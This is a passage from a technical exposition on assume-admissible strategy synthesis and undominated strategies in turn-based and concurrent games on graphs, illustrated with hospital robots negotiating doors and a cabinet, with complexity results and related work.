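The objective Ωᵢ requires player i to play consistently with an admissible strategy and to achieve φᵢ whenever all the co-players also play consistently with admissible strategies. Brenguier and colleagues proved that player i has a strategy satisfying the assume-admissible rule exactly when it can force Ωᵢ whatever the co-players do. This reduces the problem to an ordinary game against a hostile opponent, for which algorithms already exist.

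Unlike the delivery robot that made an assumption false by never leaving its bay, player i cannot win by making the assumption in Ωᵢ false. The co-players always have admissible strategies, and when they use them, the resulting play satisfies every Φⱼ, whatever player i does.

### A flag for the first value-lowering move

Ωᵢ is still not a Muller objective, because a single move early in the play can violate G(Eᵢ). The algorithm therefore adds a three-valued flag to each state. The flag starts at 0 and changes at most once, when some player first makes a move that lowers its own value. In the table, Mᵢ stands for Φᵢ without the condition G(Eᵢ).

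| Flag | What has happened | What player i must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No player has lowered its own value | Mᵢ, and also φᵢ if Mⱼ holds for every co-player j |
| ⊤ | A co-player was the first to lower its own value | Mᵢ |
| ⊥ | Player i was the first to lower its own value | Player i has lost |

The enlarged game has three times as many states and a Muller objective. In the trolley game, suppose player 1 always sends the trolley straight to the ward. If player 2 always returns it, the flag stays at 0 and player 1 achieves φ₁. If player 2 pushes it down the stairs, the flag changes to ⊤, and M₁ holds because s₃ has value −1. Player 1 therefore wins the enlarged game in both cases, although in the second the ward gets no more medicine.

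The flag also has a side effect, which follows from the definitions but is not a result in the paper. Once the flag is ⊤, it no longer records player i's value-lowering moves. A play that ends in states of value −1 also satisfies Mᵢ automatically. The algorithm can therefore return a strategy that stops pursuing player i's objective as soon as a co-player makes a bad move, even if player i could still succeed with help. That strategy satisfies clause 2, because admissible co-players never set the flag to ⊤, but it is dominated and so violates clause 1.

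The designer can repair this by switching to a best-effort strategy for φᵢ when the flag becomes ⊤. The switch does not affect clause 2, for the same reason. While the flag is 0, the original strategy already passes the local test for admissibility. It forces a win if player i can, and otherwise wins when the co-players continue with admissible strategies. The repaired strategy therefore satisfies both clauses.

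### How hard the computation is

For Muller objectives, deciding whether the rule has a solution is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide this using memory polynomial in the size of the game, though it may need exponential time. This result assumes that each objective is represented by a logical circuit that tests whether a given set of states is on the objective's list, since the list itself could be exponentially long.

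Ordinary two-player Muller games in this representation are already PSPACE-complete, so taking the co-players' objectives into account does not put the problem in a higher complexity class. The proof that the rule is at least as hard again uses the trivial objective, which every play satisfies. If the hostile opponent in an ordinary game is given this objective, all its strategies become admissible, so the assume-admissible rule requires a strategy that wins against all of them. If a solution exists, computing the strategies takes at most exponential time.

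For Büchi objectives, the problem is P-complete, so polynomial time is enough. The condition Mᵢ then becomes a single Büchi condition. Provided that player i has not lowered its own value, Mᵢ holds exactly when the play visits at least one of the following infinitely often:

- a goal state of value 0 or 1
- a help state
- a state of value −1

The full objective of the enlarged game is then a parity condition with four priorities. A parity condition assigns a number, called a priority, to each state, and a play succeeds if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Such games can take a long time to solve when there are many priorities, but with four they can be solved in polynomial time.

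Another, more general way to solve the problem is to write the rule as a formula of strategy logic, a language for statements about which strategies exist. Brenguier and colleagues note that the resulting algorithms would not have the best possible worst-case running time.

### Large games

Even a polynomial algorithm is of little use if the game graph is too large to build. A hospital with several robots, dozens of doors and exact positions along every corridor has an enormous number of states, because each combination is a separate state. Abstraction reduces this number by grouping states into blocks, such as all the positions along one corridor. The same player must choose in every state of a block, and the blocks that a play visits must be enough to determine whether the play satisfies each player's objective.

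The grouping hides some details, so a single move from a block may lead to any of several other blocks. Applying the ordinary algorithm to the graph of blocks would be unsound, because a strategy that is admissible in the smaller game may be dominated in the real one, or vice versa.

The algorithm computes a cautious and a generous version of each set it needs. It finds the blocks from which player i can certainly force a win by letting the opponents decide where each uncertain move leads, and the blocks from which player i might be able to force a win by letting player i decide. It computes both versions of the value-preserving moves and help states in a similar way.

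The algorithm then combines these versions so that any error counts against player i. Player i may use only moves that certainly preserve its value, and may count only states that are certainly help states. The co-players may use every move that might preserve theirs, so the smaller game still includes all their admissible behaviour. If player i's value at the start is known for certain and player i can win this harder game, then it has a strategy that satisfies the assume-admissible rule in the real game.

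If player i cannot win the harder game, the real game may still have a solution, and the designer can try again with smaller blocks. Because the rule is rectangular, the designer can also choose a different grouping for each player, compute the strategies separately and combine them. The 2015 paper leaves a prototype tool to future work, so it does not measure how large a game the method can handle.

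The algorithm relies on the players taking turns. When only one player chooses the next state, a fall in that player's value at that step results from its own choice, and the flag can record it. If players move simultaneously, as when two robots reach a doorway at the same instant, a player's value can fall because of the combination of moves, even if its own move was sensible. Basset and colleagues extended the theory to simultaneous-move games, in which players may also need to randomize their moves.

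## Undominated strategies when agents move at the same time

The thrower in the first snowball game needed to flip a coin because the two players chose at the same instant, so a thrower with any fixed plan could miss every time. A theory of undominated strategies for simultaneous moves therefore has to include randomised strategies and define what it means for one to win. Basset and colleagues developed such a theory for any number of players. Earlier work on admissibility in games on graphs had covered only turn-based games.

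### Two doors and a cabinet

The running example has two players and four states. In a hospital version, the delivery robot (player 1) and the cleaner (player 2) stand before an outer door that opens only if both push in the same round. Behind it is an inner door that works the same way, and behind that is the dispensary. The dispensary has a locked cabinet with a left and a right button for each robot. The cabinet opens when both robots press the same side in the same round. The delivery robot's objective is to open the cabinet. The cleaner only has to reach the dispensary, so it succeeds before either robot presses a button.

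| State | Delivery robot's moves | Cleaner's moves | The game moves on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ (outer door) | wait (a), push (b) | wait (a′), push (b′) | both push |
| s₁ (inner door) | wait (c), push (d) | wait (c′), push (d′) | both push |
| s₂ (dispensary) | left (f), right (g) | left (f′), right (g′) | both press the same side |
| Trg (cabinet open) | any | any | never |

If the condition in the last column fails, the state stays the same and the robots choose again. Neither robot can force its objective, even with a coin, because the other can wait at the outer door forever. The dispensary works like the first snowball game, so the delivery robot needs a coin there to guarantee a match with probability 1.

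Three strategies for the delivery robot are enough to show most of the theory:

- The waiting strategy (σ₁ in the paper) waits at the outer door forever.
- The fixed strategy (σ₂) pushes at both doors and then always presses left.
- The coin strategy (σ₃) pushes at both doors and then tosses a fair coin in every round to choose a button.

### Two versions of dominance

Sure and almost-sure winning also apply to a single pair of strategies, one for the delivery robot and one for the cleaner. A play is possible under the pair if each of its finite beginnings has positive probability.

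Dominance compares two strategies by the co-player behaviours they win against, so it also has two versions, one that counts only sure wins and one that counts almost-sure wins. In the next table, "almost surely" means with probability 1 but not surely.

| Delivery robot's strategy | Cleaner pushes, then always left | Cleaner pushes, then always right | Cleaner pushes, then tosses a coin | Cleaner never pushes |
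|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | loses | loses | loses | loses |
| Fixed | wins surely | loses | wins almost surely | loses |
| Coin | wins almost surely | wins almost surely | wins almost surely | loses |

If almost-sure wins count, the coin strategy dominates the fixed one. It wins in every column where the fixed strategy does, and also in the second. Beyond these four columns, it still wins wherever the fixed strategy does, because it wins against every cleaner that lets the delivery robot into the dispensary with probability 1, and no strategy can open the cabinet without entering the dispensary.

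If only sure wins count, the order reverses and the fixed strategy dominates the coin strategy. The fixed strategy still wins in the first column, but the coin strategy no longer wins against any cleaner, because whatever the cleaner presses, the coin can come up the other way in every round. The coin strategy is admissible in the almost-sure sense and the fixed strategy in the sure sense, but proving this requires the theorem below.

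The fixed strategy dominates the waiting strategy in both senses. Basset and colleagues say the coin strategy also dominates the waiting strategy in both senses, but by their definition these two tie in the sure sense, because neither surely wins against any opposing strategy.

An engineer therefore has to specify the kind of win before asking whether a strategy is dominated. This also applies to the co-players, because assuming that the cleaner avoids dominated strategies can rule out different behaviour depending on whether its builders wanted success on every possible play or success with probability 1.

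### Keeping the best available value

In this game, a history's value depends only on the current state. The delivery robot's sure and almost-sure values differ only in the dispensary.

| State | Value in the sure sense | Value in the almost-sure sense |
|---|---|---|
| Outer door | 0 | 0 |
| Inner door | 0 | 0 |
| Dispensary | 0 | 1 |
| Cabinet open | 1 | 1 |

Basset and colleagues call a strategy strongly cooperative optimal if it attains the best available value at every history it can reach. This is Faella's test for two-player turn-based games, where a strategy is admissible exactly when, at each such history, it forces a win if the value is 1 and wins against at least one co-player behaviour if the value is 0.

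In the almost-sure sense, the coin strategy passes the test. The fixed strategy fails because the robot could force a win in the dispensary, and pressing left forever does not force one. In the sure sense, the fixed strategy passes and the coin strategy fails, because the coin strategy attains −1 in the dispensary, where the robot could attain 0. The waiting strategy fails in both senses.

With simultaneous moves, a strategy can pass the test and still be dominated. Suppose the delivery robot follows the coin strategy but waits for one round when it first reaches the inner door. The wait does not lower its value in the almost-sure sense, because the cleaner can still push later. But a cleaner might push the inner door in that first round and never again. The original coin strategy wins against this cleaner, while the altered one misses its only chance to win.

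Nor is there any cleaner against which the wait pays. If the cleaner pushes in that round, a robot that pushed too is now in the dispensary, where it wins with probability 1. If the cleaner waits, the door stays shut either way, and both versions of the strategy carry on identically from the same history. So the version that wastes a round is dominated. (The preprint once states this the wrong way round, with the wasteful strategy as the better one, and its introduction also mislabels the moves in the dispensary.)

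Such a mistake is impossible in a turn-based game, where a player's own move cannot raise its value from 0 to 1. In a concurrent game, the robot's push raises its value if the cleaner pushes at the same moment. A robot that waits gives up that possibility even though its value never falls, so a test that detects only falling values will miss the loss.

### Comparing single moves

The second condition compares individual moves. Let x and y be two moves available after a history h. Move y is at least as good as x at h if every strategy that plays x at h has a counterpart that plays y at h and wins whenever the original does. If each is at least as good as the other, the moves are equivalent. If y is at least as good as x but not the reverse, y dominates x at h. A move is locally admissible if no other move dominates it, and a strategy is locally admissible if it plays only such moves.

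Checking this directly would mean going through infinitely many strategies. For pure moves, Basset and colleagues proved that the values of the next states are enough. Write s(x, c) for the next state when the player makes move x and the co-players make the joint move c. Then y is at least as good as x exactly when two things hold for every c:

1. The value after s(x, c) is no higher than the value after s(y, c).
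2. If both of these values are 0, then s(x, c) and s(y, c) are the same state.

The second requirement is needed because at value 0 the outcome depends on the co-players. If x and y lead to different states of value 0, the co-players can see which state the game has reached, so they can help in the first and obstruct in the second. A strategy that plays x then wins where no strategy that plays y does, because value 0 means the player cannot force a win after y. If the two moves lead to the same state, this problem does not arise, because the player can continue after y just as it would have after x. At values 1 and −1 it does not matter which state the game is in, because the player can force a win at 1 and cannot win at −1.

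Each state has finitely many moves, so the test is a finite comparison once the values are known. For the delivery robot it gives these results:

| State | Moves compared | Sure sense | Almost-sure sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer door | wait, push | neither is as good as the other | neither is as good as the other |
| Inner door | wait, push | neither is as good as the other | push dominates wait |
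| Dispensary | left, right | neither is as good as the other | equivalent |

The inner door shows why the wasted round was a mistake. If the cleaner pushes, waiting leaves the robot at value 0, while pushing takes it to the dispensary, which has value 1 in the almost-sure sense.

At the outer door, the same comparison gives a different result. If the cleaner pushes, waiting leaves the robots where they are and pushing takes them to the inner door. These are different states, both of value 0. A cleaner could refuse to push once it is at the inner door, but push the outer door again if it is still closed in the next round. Dominance takes every behaviour into account, even one this odd, so waiting is locally admissible at the outer door.

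Waiting is locally admissible in every round, so the waiting strategy can consist entirely of locally admissible moves (its moves in the other states never matter, and they can be chosen to be locally admissible too). Yet this strategy can never win. No single wait rules out winning, because the robot could still push in the next round.

The fixed strategy is a second example, but only in the almost-sure sense. The robot can press left in one round and still win with probability 1 by starting to toss a coin in the next. Left and right are therefore equivalent in any given round, and the fixed strategy makes only locally admissible moves. But pressing left forever loses to a cleaner that always presses right. Checking moves one at a time can't detect this failure, because it only occurs when the robot repeats the move forever.

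### Moves that mix several choices

The infinitely many randomised moves need no separate test, because a randomised move is never better at a given history than any one of the pure moves it mixes.

Suppose a robot's strategy tosses a coin between left and right after some history, and wins almost surely against a certain cleaner. It must then win with probability 1 after either outcome, because a positive chance of failure after one would bring the overall probability below 1. A robot that always presses left at that point therefore also wins almost surely against the same cleaner. The same holds for sure wins, since removing possible plays cannot introduce a losing one. Mixing therefore requires more of the co-players than a pure move does, because they have to cooperate whichever way the coin falls.

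Basset and colleagues derive from this that a mixed move is locally admissible exactly when all the pure moves in it are locally admissible and equivalent to one another. A pure move is locally admissible if no other pure move dominates it.

In the dispensary, left and right are equivalent in the almost-sure sense, so any mixture of them is allowed. They are not equivalent in the sure sense, and left dominates an even mixture. If the cleaner presses left, a robot that presses left is sure to open the cabinet in that round, whereas a robot that chooses by coin flip can fail whatever the cleaner presses. At the outer door, mixing "wait" and "push" is dominated in both senses.

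This is consistent with the delivery robot needing a coin to win in the dispensary, because it does not need the coin in any particular round. It could press left for the first thousand rounds and lose only time, provided that it goes back to tossing the coin afterwards.

The rule also gives an example, in the sure sense, of a dominated strategy that is strongly cooperative optimal. Suppose the robot tosses a coin in its first round in the dispensary and presses left from then on. If the cleaner always presses left, they open the cabinet within two rounds however the coin falls, so the robot's strategy attains value 0, the best available. But pressing left from the start dominates this strategy, because it also wins against a cleaner that presses left once and then always presses right, while the coin-tossing strategy might not.

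A more troubling consequence, which the paper does not discuss, appears in de Alfaro and colleagues' second snowball game, the one with the hill. A player that runs with probability 0.01 in each round gets home with probability at least 0.99, but with probability exactly 1 only if the opponent never throws. Running at once succeeds against every such opponent, and also against any opponent that first throws in a later round. So in the almost-sure sense, running at once dominates the strategy that nearly always succeeds, even though running at once is certain to fail against an immediate throw.

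Both versions of dominance treat a 99 per cent chance of winning as a failure. According to *a survey of stochastic omega regular games*, winning almost surely and winning with probability arbitrarily close to 1 coincide in turn-based games, even those with chance moves, but not in concurrent ones. So a player in a turn-based game never has to choose between these two guarantees. Neither version of admissibility is suitable for choosing between running and hiding when a 99 per cent chance of winning would be good enough.

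### The two conditions together

Each condition rules out a strategy that the other allows. Local admissibility rules out the robot strategy that wastes a round at the inner door, and strong cooperative optimality rules out the one that waits outside forever. The main theorem of Basset and colleagues is that, in both senses of admissibility, a strategy is admissible exactly when it is locally admissible and strongly cooperative optimal.

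One direction of the proof shows that a strategy with either fault is dominated. Suppose a strategy makes a dominated move after some history. A new strategy can make the better move there instead. It then keeps the old continuation wherever the old move could have led to the same next state and that continuation was as good as any, and elsewhere it plays as well as it can. By the value test, the new strategy wins whenever the old one does. By the same test, the co-players have some joint move against which the better move leads to a higher value than the old move. If the old move then leads to a hopeless position, only the new strategy wins when the co-players help from there on. If the old move leads to value 0 and the new one to value 1, co-players who obstruct will defeat only the old strategy.

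If all the moves are locally admissible but the strategy falls short of the best value somewhere, switching to a better continuation there improves it in the same way.

The other direction needs one more lemma. Suppose that σ satisfies both conditions and that another strategy σ′ wins whenever σ does. Then σ′ dominates σ only if it also wins somewhere that σ loses. At every history that both can reach, the move of σ′ must be at least as good as the move of σ. No move dominates the move of σ, so the two moves are equivalent. By the lemma, equivalent locally admissible moves lead to each state of value 0 with the same probability, and to the states of value 1 with the same total probability, whatever the co-players do.

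Applying this round by round shows that σ and σ′ produce the same histories with the same probabilities as long as the value stays at 0. If the play enters a history of value 1, it does so with equal probability under both strategies, and both win from there (σ because it is strongly cooperative optimal, and σ′ because one can improve it to do so if necessary). If the value falls to −1, both lose. If it stays at 0 forever, both strategies generate the same plays, with the same results. So σ′ wins in exactly the cases where σ wins.

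The theorem lets us list all the delivery robot's admissible strategies. The list below follows from the value test and is not in the paper.

| State | Admissible in the sure sense | Admissible in the almost-sure sense |
|---|---|---|
| Outer door | push again and again, with any finite waits between pushes, and never leave it to a coin | the same |
| Inner door | the same as at the outer door | push in every round |
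| Dispensary | press either button in each round, in any fixed pattern | anything that wins with probability 1, such as a fair coin in every round |

The cleaner's list is shorter. At the outer door it has the same options as the delivery robot. At the inner door it must push in every round, in both senses, because its objective is to reach the dispensary and a joint push achieves that at once. Nothing it does afterwards affects the objective. For this cleaner, the two versions of the assumption rule out the same behaviour.

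### When one condition is enough

In turn-based games with pure strategies, strong cooperative optimality implies local admissibility. The player's own move decides the next state, so a dominated move leads to a lower value than some other move, and a strategy that makes it does not achieve the best value available.

For safety objectives, the other condition suffices. Sure and almost-sure winning also coincide for these objectives, because a play that violates a safety objective does so after finitely many rounds. If the strategies allow such a play, a violation has positive probability, so the win is not almost sure.

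To see why local admissibility is enough, assume that each state records whether the play has already entered a forbidden state, so that a violation is permanent. After a history of value 1, a locally admissible move keeps the value at 1 whatever the co-players do, because otherwise the move of a winning strategy would dominate it. After a history of value 0, a locally admissible move leaves the co-players at least one choice that avoids value −1, because otherwise any move that left such a choice would dominate it. If the co-players always make that choice, the value never reaches −1, so the play never enters a forbidden state and the player wins. A strategy that uses only locally admissible moves therefore attains the best available value after every history. A robot with a safety objective can delay acting indefinitely, because it has no goal that it must eventually reach.

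### Whether an admissible strategy always exists

Every concurrent game of this kind has an admissible strategy in both senses, which can be constructed using the theorem. After a history of value 1, the player uses a winning strategy. After a history of value 0, it picks a play on which it wins and follows the moves in that play. If another move dominates one of these, the player substitutes a locally admissible move that is at least as good. As long as the co-players make their planned moves, the value test ensures that the play either continues as planned or reaches value 1. Whenever the co-players deviate, the player picks a new winning play if one remains. The strategy is admissible because all its moves are locally admissible and it can still win with the co-players' help whenever any strategy could.

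Basset and colleagues make the stronger claim that for every strategy σ there is an admissible strategy that wins whenever σ does. This holds in the sure sense, because one can replace each random choice in σ with one of its possible outcomes, which removes plays without adding any, and then replace dominated moves with better ones.

The stronger statement fails in the almost-sure sense. The following counterexample is not from the paper but uses only its definitions. If the cleaner has a third button in the dispensary that permanently locks the cabinet, the delivery robot can no longer force a win there, so the dispensary now has value 0 in the almost-sure sense too. The coin strategy still wins almost surely once both robots are inside, if the cleaner never presses the lock button.

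Any strategy that wins in every case where the coin strategy wins must keep randomising forever, because if it became predictable from some round on, a cleaner could press the opposite side every time. Suppose we change such a strategy so that, in one round where it randomises between left and right, it presses left instead. By the argument about mixed moves, the changed strategy still wins wherever the original did. It also wins against a cleaner that tosses a coin until that round, presses left in it, and presses the lock in the next, whereas the original has a positive chance of failing against this cleaner. The changed strategy therefore dominates the original. The same change in a later round produces a strategy that dominates this one, so the improvements never end in an admissible strategy. Always pressing left is admissible in this game, but it does not win in every case where the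 coin strategy does.

Suppose both robots start in the dispensary and the cleaner's objective is never to lock the cabinet. The cleaner's admissible strategies are then exactly those that never press the lock, and the coin strategy wins almost surely against all of them. The coin strategy therefore satisfies the second clause of the assume-admissible rule, but it fails the first, as does every other strategy that satisfies the second. The rule therefore has no solution here in the almost-sure sense, even though the delivery robot needs only the second clause for its own guarantee and could get it by tossing a coin. Berwanger's result rules out this situation in turn-based games.

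## Computing an assume-admissible strategy when agents move at the same time

In the turn-based algorithm, one hostile opponent replaces all the co-players, and the player's new objective excuses a loss if the opponent behaves as no admissible co-player would. Basset and colleagues use the same idea for simultaneous moves, but the new game also has to keep a record that the player cannot see. To compute a strategy for player i, the method proceeds as follows:

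1. Compute every player's value in every state, in the chosen sense (sure or almost sure), and delete every move that is not locally admissible.
2. Add to each state a record of the joint move that has just led to it.
3. Hide the record, so that player i still sees only the original states, and let a single opponent choose the moves of all the co-players.
4. Look for a pure strategy with which player i surely achieves the objective given below.
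5. In the original game, follow that strategy until player i's value becomes 1, then switch to a strategy that wins from there, randomising if necessary.
6. If the result gives up a chance of winning that another continuation would keep, switch to that continuation.

The fourth step requires a sure win with pure moves, even when the original problem is to win almost surely. As in the turn-based algorithm, a player's value must depend only on the current state.

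### Why the game has to record moves

Deleting moves enforces local admissibility, but not strong cooperative optimality. A cleaner that waits at the outer door forever makes only locally admissible moves, but its strategy can never win. The algorithm has to rule out this strategy without ruling out one where the cleaner keeps pushing while the delivery robot waits, even though both produce the same sequence of states, with the robots at the outer door in every round.

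The record of moves separates the two cases. A player seeks help in a round if its value is 0 and the others could have answered its move differently, in a way that leads to another state where the player can still win. At the outer door this gives:

| Delivery robot | Cleaner | Next state | Does the cleaner seek help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | outer door | no |
| push | wait | outer door | no |
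| wait | push | outer door | yes |
| push | push | inner door | yes |

In the last row, the cleaner counts as seeking help because the delivery robot could have waited, which would have kept them at the outer door with the cleaner's value still 0. The others' alternative answer counts even if the algorithm has deleted it, because dominance is defined over every behaviour of the others.

Seeking help has the same role here as the help states in turn-based games. Suppose a player loses and its value stays at 0 forever. Its strategy may still be admissible if the player sought help infinitely often, but is dominated if the player stopped seeking help at some point. In a turn-based game, we can tell which happened from the states alone, so we don't need to record moves.

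Player i must not see the record, because in the original game a history contains only states. A delivery robot that could see the cleaner's unanswered pushes might learn that the cleaner pushes in every second round and time its own pushes to match, which the real robot could not do. It makes no difference whether the opponent sees the record, since a sure win has to defeat every sequence of moves the opponent could make.

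### The objective and the equivalence theorem

For a co-player j, let V₁(j) and V₀(j) be the states where j's value is 1 and 0, and let H(j) be the states reached just after j has sought help. Once the dominated moves are gone, a play is consistent with an admissible strategy of j when it satisfies

Aⱼ = (F V₁(j) → φⱼ) ∧ (G V₀(j) → (φⱼ ∨ GF H(j))).

The formula requires co-player j to achieve its objective φⱼ if its value ever reaches 1. If its value stays at 0 throughout, j must either achieve φⱼ or seek help infinitely often. If its value falls to −1, the formula requires nothing of j.

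Player i's objective in the new game then amounts to

Ωᵢ = (Aⱼ for every co-player j) → (φᵢ ∨ F V₁(i)).

Player i must achieve φᵢ or reach a state of value 1, unless the play shows that some co-player used a dominated strategy. Reaching a state of value 1 counts as success because player i can force a win from there. The turn-based algorithm needed a flag for the first move that lowers the value, but deleting dominated moves makes the flag unnecessary here.

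Basset and colleagues proved that player i has a strategy satisfying the assume-admissible rule if and only if it has a pure strategy that surely achieves Ωᵢ in the new game. The "if" direction follows from the construction. Against admissible co-players, the play satisfies every Aⱼ (with probability 1 in the almost-sure sense), so the constructed strategy either achieves φᵢ or reaches value 1 and wins from there. The last step of the method makes the strategy admissible and preserves these wins, because it changes the strategy only where it had no chance of winning.

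For the other direction, suppose that some play satisfies every Aⱼ but defeats player i's strategy in the new game. In the original game, each co-player can repeat its moves from that play as long as the states match those in the play. If they stop matching, the co-player switches to a strategy that attains the best value still available. These co-player strategies are admissible and together defeat player i's strategy, so that strategy did not satisfy the rule.

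### Why pure moves are enough at value 0

It is enough to search for pure strategies, even though the delivery robot must randomize in the dispensary. The robot's value there is already 1 in the almost-sure sense, so it has switched to its winning strategy by then.

At value 0, an admissible strategy can mix only equivalent moves, which lead either to the same state of value 0 or to states that all have value 1 or all have value −1. Player i can therefore replace the mixture with one of its moves. This doesn't change the play while the value stays at 0, and the play still reaches value 1 in the same cases.

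This argument relies on the first clause of the rule, which requires player i's own strategy to be admissible. In the lock-button example (not from the paper), the coin strategy satisfies only the second clause, so the method finds no solution.

### The method applied to the two doors

In the original game, which has no lock button, the cleaner's only objective is to reach the dispensary. In the almost-sure sense, the first step deletes only the move of waiting at the inner door, for each robot. Both moves remain available at the outer door, and all the buttons remain available in the dispensary.

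The delivery robot's value becomes 1 in the dispensary, so in the new game it only has to get there, unless the cleaner's play is inadmissible. It can do this by pushing the outer door in every round until the door opens. If the cleaner never pushes, the cleaner never seeks help and never reaches the dispensary, so A₂ is false and the delivery robot doesn't have to reach the dispensary. If the cleaner ever pushes, the outer door opens. Both robots then push the inner door, their only remaining move, and enter the dispensary.

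The delivery robot now switches to a strategy that wins with probability 1, such as tossing a fair coin in every round. The complete strategy is to push at the outer door (b), push at the inner door (d), and then press left or right with probability 1/2 each (f and g). The new game contains no history in which the cleaner waits at the inner door, because that move has been deleted. If a real cleaner does wait there, the delivery robot should keep pushing, and the last step of the method ensures that it does.

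The assume-admissible rule is stricter than admissibility here. An admissible delivery robot may push the outer door only in every second round, but a cleaner that pushes only in the other rounds is also admissible, and the two would never get in. More generally, any delivery robot that waits infinitely often at the outer door loses to an admissible cleaner that pushes exactly when the delivery robot waits. Under a strategy that satisfies the rule, the delivery robot can therefore wait there only finitely many times. The same holds for the cleaner, so if separate teams compute strategies for the two robots, both robots will push in every round from some round on.

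The rule has no solution for the delivery robot in the sure sense. Once inside, the cleaner has achieved its objective, so it may press any button without playing a dominated strategy. The cleaner could press the opposite side in every round against any pure strategy the delivery robot uses. If the delivery robot tosses a coin instead, there are still possible plays that it does not win.

### The shortcut for safety objectives

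Basset and colleagues point out that safety objectives take much less work because local admissibility is enough for them. Deleting the dominated moves leaves exactly the admissible strategies. The game doesn't need to record moves, and player i has perfect information.

Suppose the delivery robot wants to get through a narrow doorway and the cleaner's only objective is never to collide. If both go at the same time, they collide. The cleaner can stay safe by waiting, so going is a dominated move for it and the algorithm deletes it. The delivery robot can then go immediately and be sure of getting through, although no strategy guarantees this against an arbitrary cleaner. The shortcut works even though the delivery robot's objective is not a safety objective, because the record is needed only to judge the co-players.

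### What the designer has to supply

The method needs the full game graph, including every move of every co-player. The test for local admissibility compares two moves against each possible answer, so leaving one move out of the model can change which moves are dominated. The cleaner's lock button, for example, lowers the delivery robot's value in the dispensary from 1 to 0.

It also requires knowing every co-player's objective and whether that player wants to achieve it surely or almost surely. For example, if the cleaner's objective were to stay out of the dispensary, its only locally admissible move at the inner door would be to wait, and the delivery robot's problem would have no solution.

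Finally, all the players must see the current state. In *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information*, Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues (2017) studied two-player games with pure strategies in which the players do not all see it. In a hospital version of their first example, the cleaner may unlock a door at any time, after which it stays unlocked. The delivery robot cannot see the lock and has only one attempt at the door. Waiting four rounds before the attempt dominates waiting three, waiting five dominates four, and so on, while waiting forever never succeeds. Every strategy is dominated, so the robot has no admissible strategy. They proved that safety objectives are the only ones that guarantee an admissible strategy in every game of this kind.

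Deleting moves one at a time also stops working. In another of their examples, player 1 chooses a or b, player 2 chooses x, y or z, and then player 1 chooses a or b again without seeing player 2's choice. A 1 in the table means a win for player 1.

| Player 1's two choices | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, then b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b, then a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, then b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

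The strategies "a, then b" and "b, then a" are admissible, so each single choice belongs to some admissible strategy. But "b, then a" dominates "a, then a", and "a, then b" dominates "b, then b". Deleting single choices therefore cannot remove the two dominated strategies and keep the two admissible ones. Even in games that end after a fixed number of moves, deciding whether some admissible strategy begins with a given move is NP-complete, although checking whether a given strategy is admissible takes polynomial time.

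The same work shows that a player has more admissible strategies when its opponent sees more. An opponent that can observe a choice might reward one option and punish the other, which gives the player a reason to consider both. The cleaner's admissible strategies therefore depend on how much the delivery robot can observe. An engineer who is unsure how much it can observe should not assume that it sees little, because that could exclude some of the cleaner's admissible strategies.

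### Cost, software and later extensions

Basset and colleagues give no complexity bound for the concurrent method and report no implementation. The usual way to solve a game of imperfect information is to track the set of situations the player considers possible, and the number of such sets can be exponential in the number of states.

With only one co-player, the algorithm can avoid the hidden record, by an argument that is not in the paper. Suppose two moves of the co-player lead to the same next state and only one of them counts as seeking help. The opponent in the new game loses nothing by choosing that one, because seeking help can only make the co-player's behaviour look more admissible. The algorithm can therefore count the transition itself as seeking help if any of the co-player's remaining moves that produce it does. Player i then knows everything relevant. For Büchi objectives,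 this leaves a parity game with three priorities, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time once it has the values. The argument fails with several co-players, because two joint moves that lead to the same state may count as seeking help by different co-players.

*Admissible Strategies in Timed Games* (Basset, Raskin and Sankur, 2017) extends the theory to games in which players also choose when to act. A player may have no admissible strategy in continuous time, even for a safety objective. When time passes in discrete steps, admissible strategies exist, and the chapter gives algorithms for assume-admissible synthesis with safety objectives.

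Endless improvement, as with the unseen lock, also occurs with numerical payoffs, even when players take turns and see everything. *Parameterized Games and Parameterized Automata* (Pauly, 2018) discusses a small game in which a player can go round a loop, hoping that the other player gives it a payoff of 2, or leave and take a payoff of 1. If it stays in the loop forever, it gets 0. Going round k + 1 times before leaving is always better than going round k times. Pauly treats the whole chain of strategies, "go round k times, then leave", as a single behaviour with a parameter k. An algorithm can decide whether a player can win for some value of such a parameter, because it only needs to check values up to an exponential bound. The paper does not cover simultaneous moves.

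### A logic of what undominated agents can enforce

*Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) uses logic to study agents that move at the same time. It extends alternating-time temporal logic, whose formulas express what a coalition of agents can enforce whatever the other agents do. The extension gives each agent a ranking of the possible plays and adds an operator for what a coalition can enforce when each of its members uses an undominated strategy.

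Their operator restricts only the coalition. Agents outside it may still play any strategy, including a dominated one, so a formula can express the assume-admissible rule's requirement on the player but not its assumption about the other players. They also use strict dominance, which rules out fewer strategies.

In their running example, two vehicles reach a crossing and each can move or wait. Each vehicle ranks crossing highest and a collision lowest. A vehicle has an undominated strategy that avoids a collision in the next step, but none that guarantees it will eventually cross. Assuming that the other vehicle also plays an undominated strategy would not help, because moving first is undominated for both. Li and colleagues note that the joint strategy in which both move and collide therefore counts as rational, and they suggest adding preferences for groups.

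Model checking means finding the states of a given game where a formula holds, and its complexity depends on the agents' preferences. If each agent cares only about the next state, the problem is PTIME-complete. The algorithm can then compare single actions instead of whole strategies, much as the local test does in Basset and colleagues' method. But such an agent cannot aim to open a cabinet behind two doors, since that depends on what happens several rounds later. For general preferences, model checking would take exponential time, because the algorithm would have to compare strategies from exponentially large sets. Li and colleagues leave to future work the case in which agents assume that their opponents also avoid dominated strategies.

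## Relying on equilibria or agreed contracts instead

The assume-admissible rule had no solution for the two robots in the narrow corridor, but a "keep left" sign on the wall would solve the problem. Nobody has to enforce the sign, because a robot that ignored it while the other obeyed would only cause a crash. Obeying the sign is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Other agreements need someone to enforce them, such as a hospital, an employer or a court. With either kind, agents that keep to the agreement can reach outcomes that none of them can force alone and that avoiding dominated strategies does not select.

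Cooperative synthesis, the simplest rule of this kind, finds one strategy for each player so that together the strategies satisfy every objective. Brenguier and colleagues object that this assumes control over every component. If one player departs from the plan, the others have no guarantee. Several other rules are meant to require less of the co-players.

### Winning under a hypothesis

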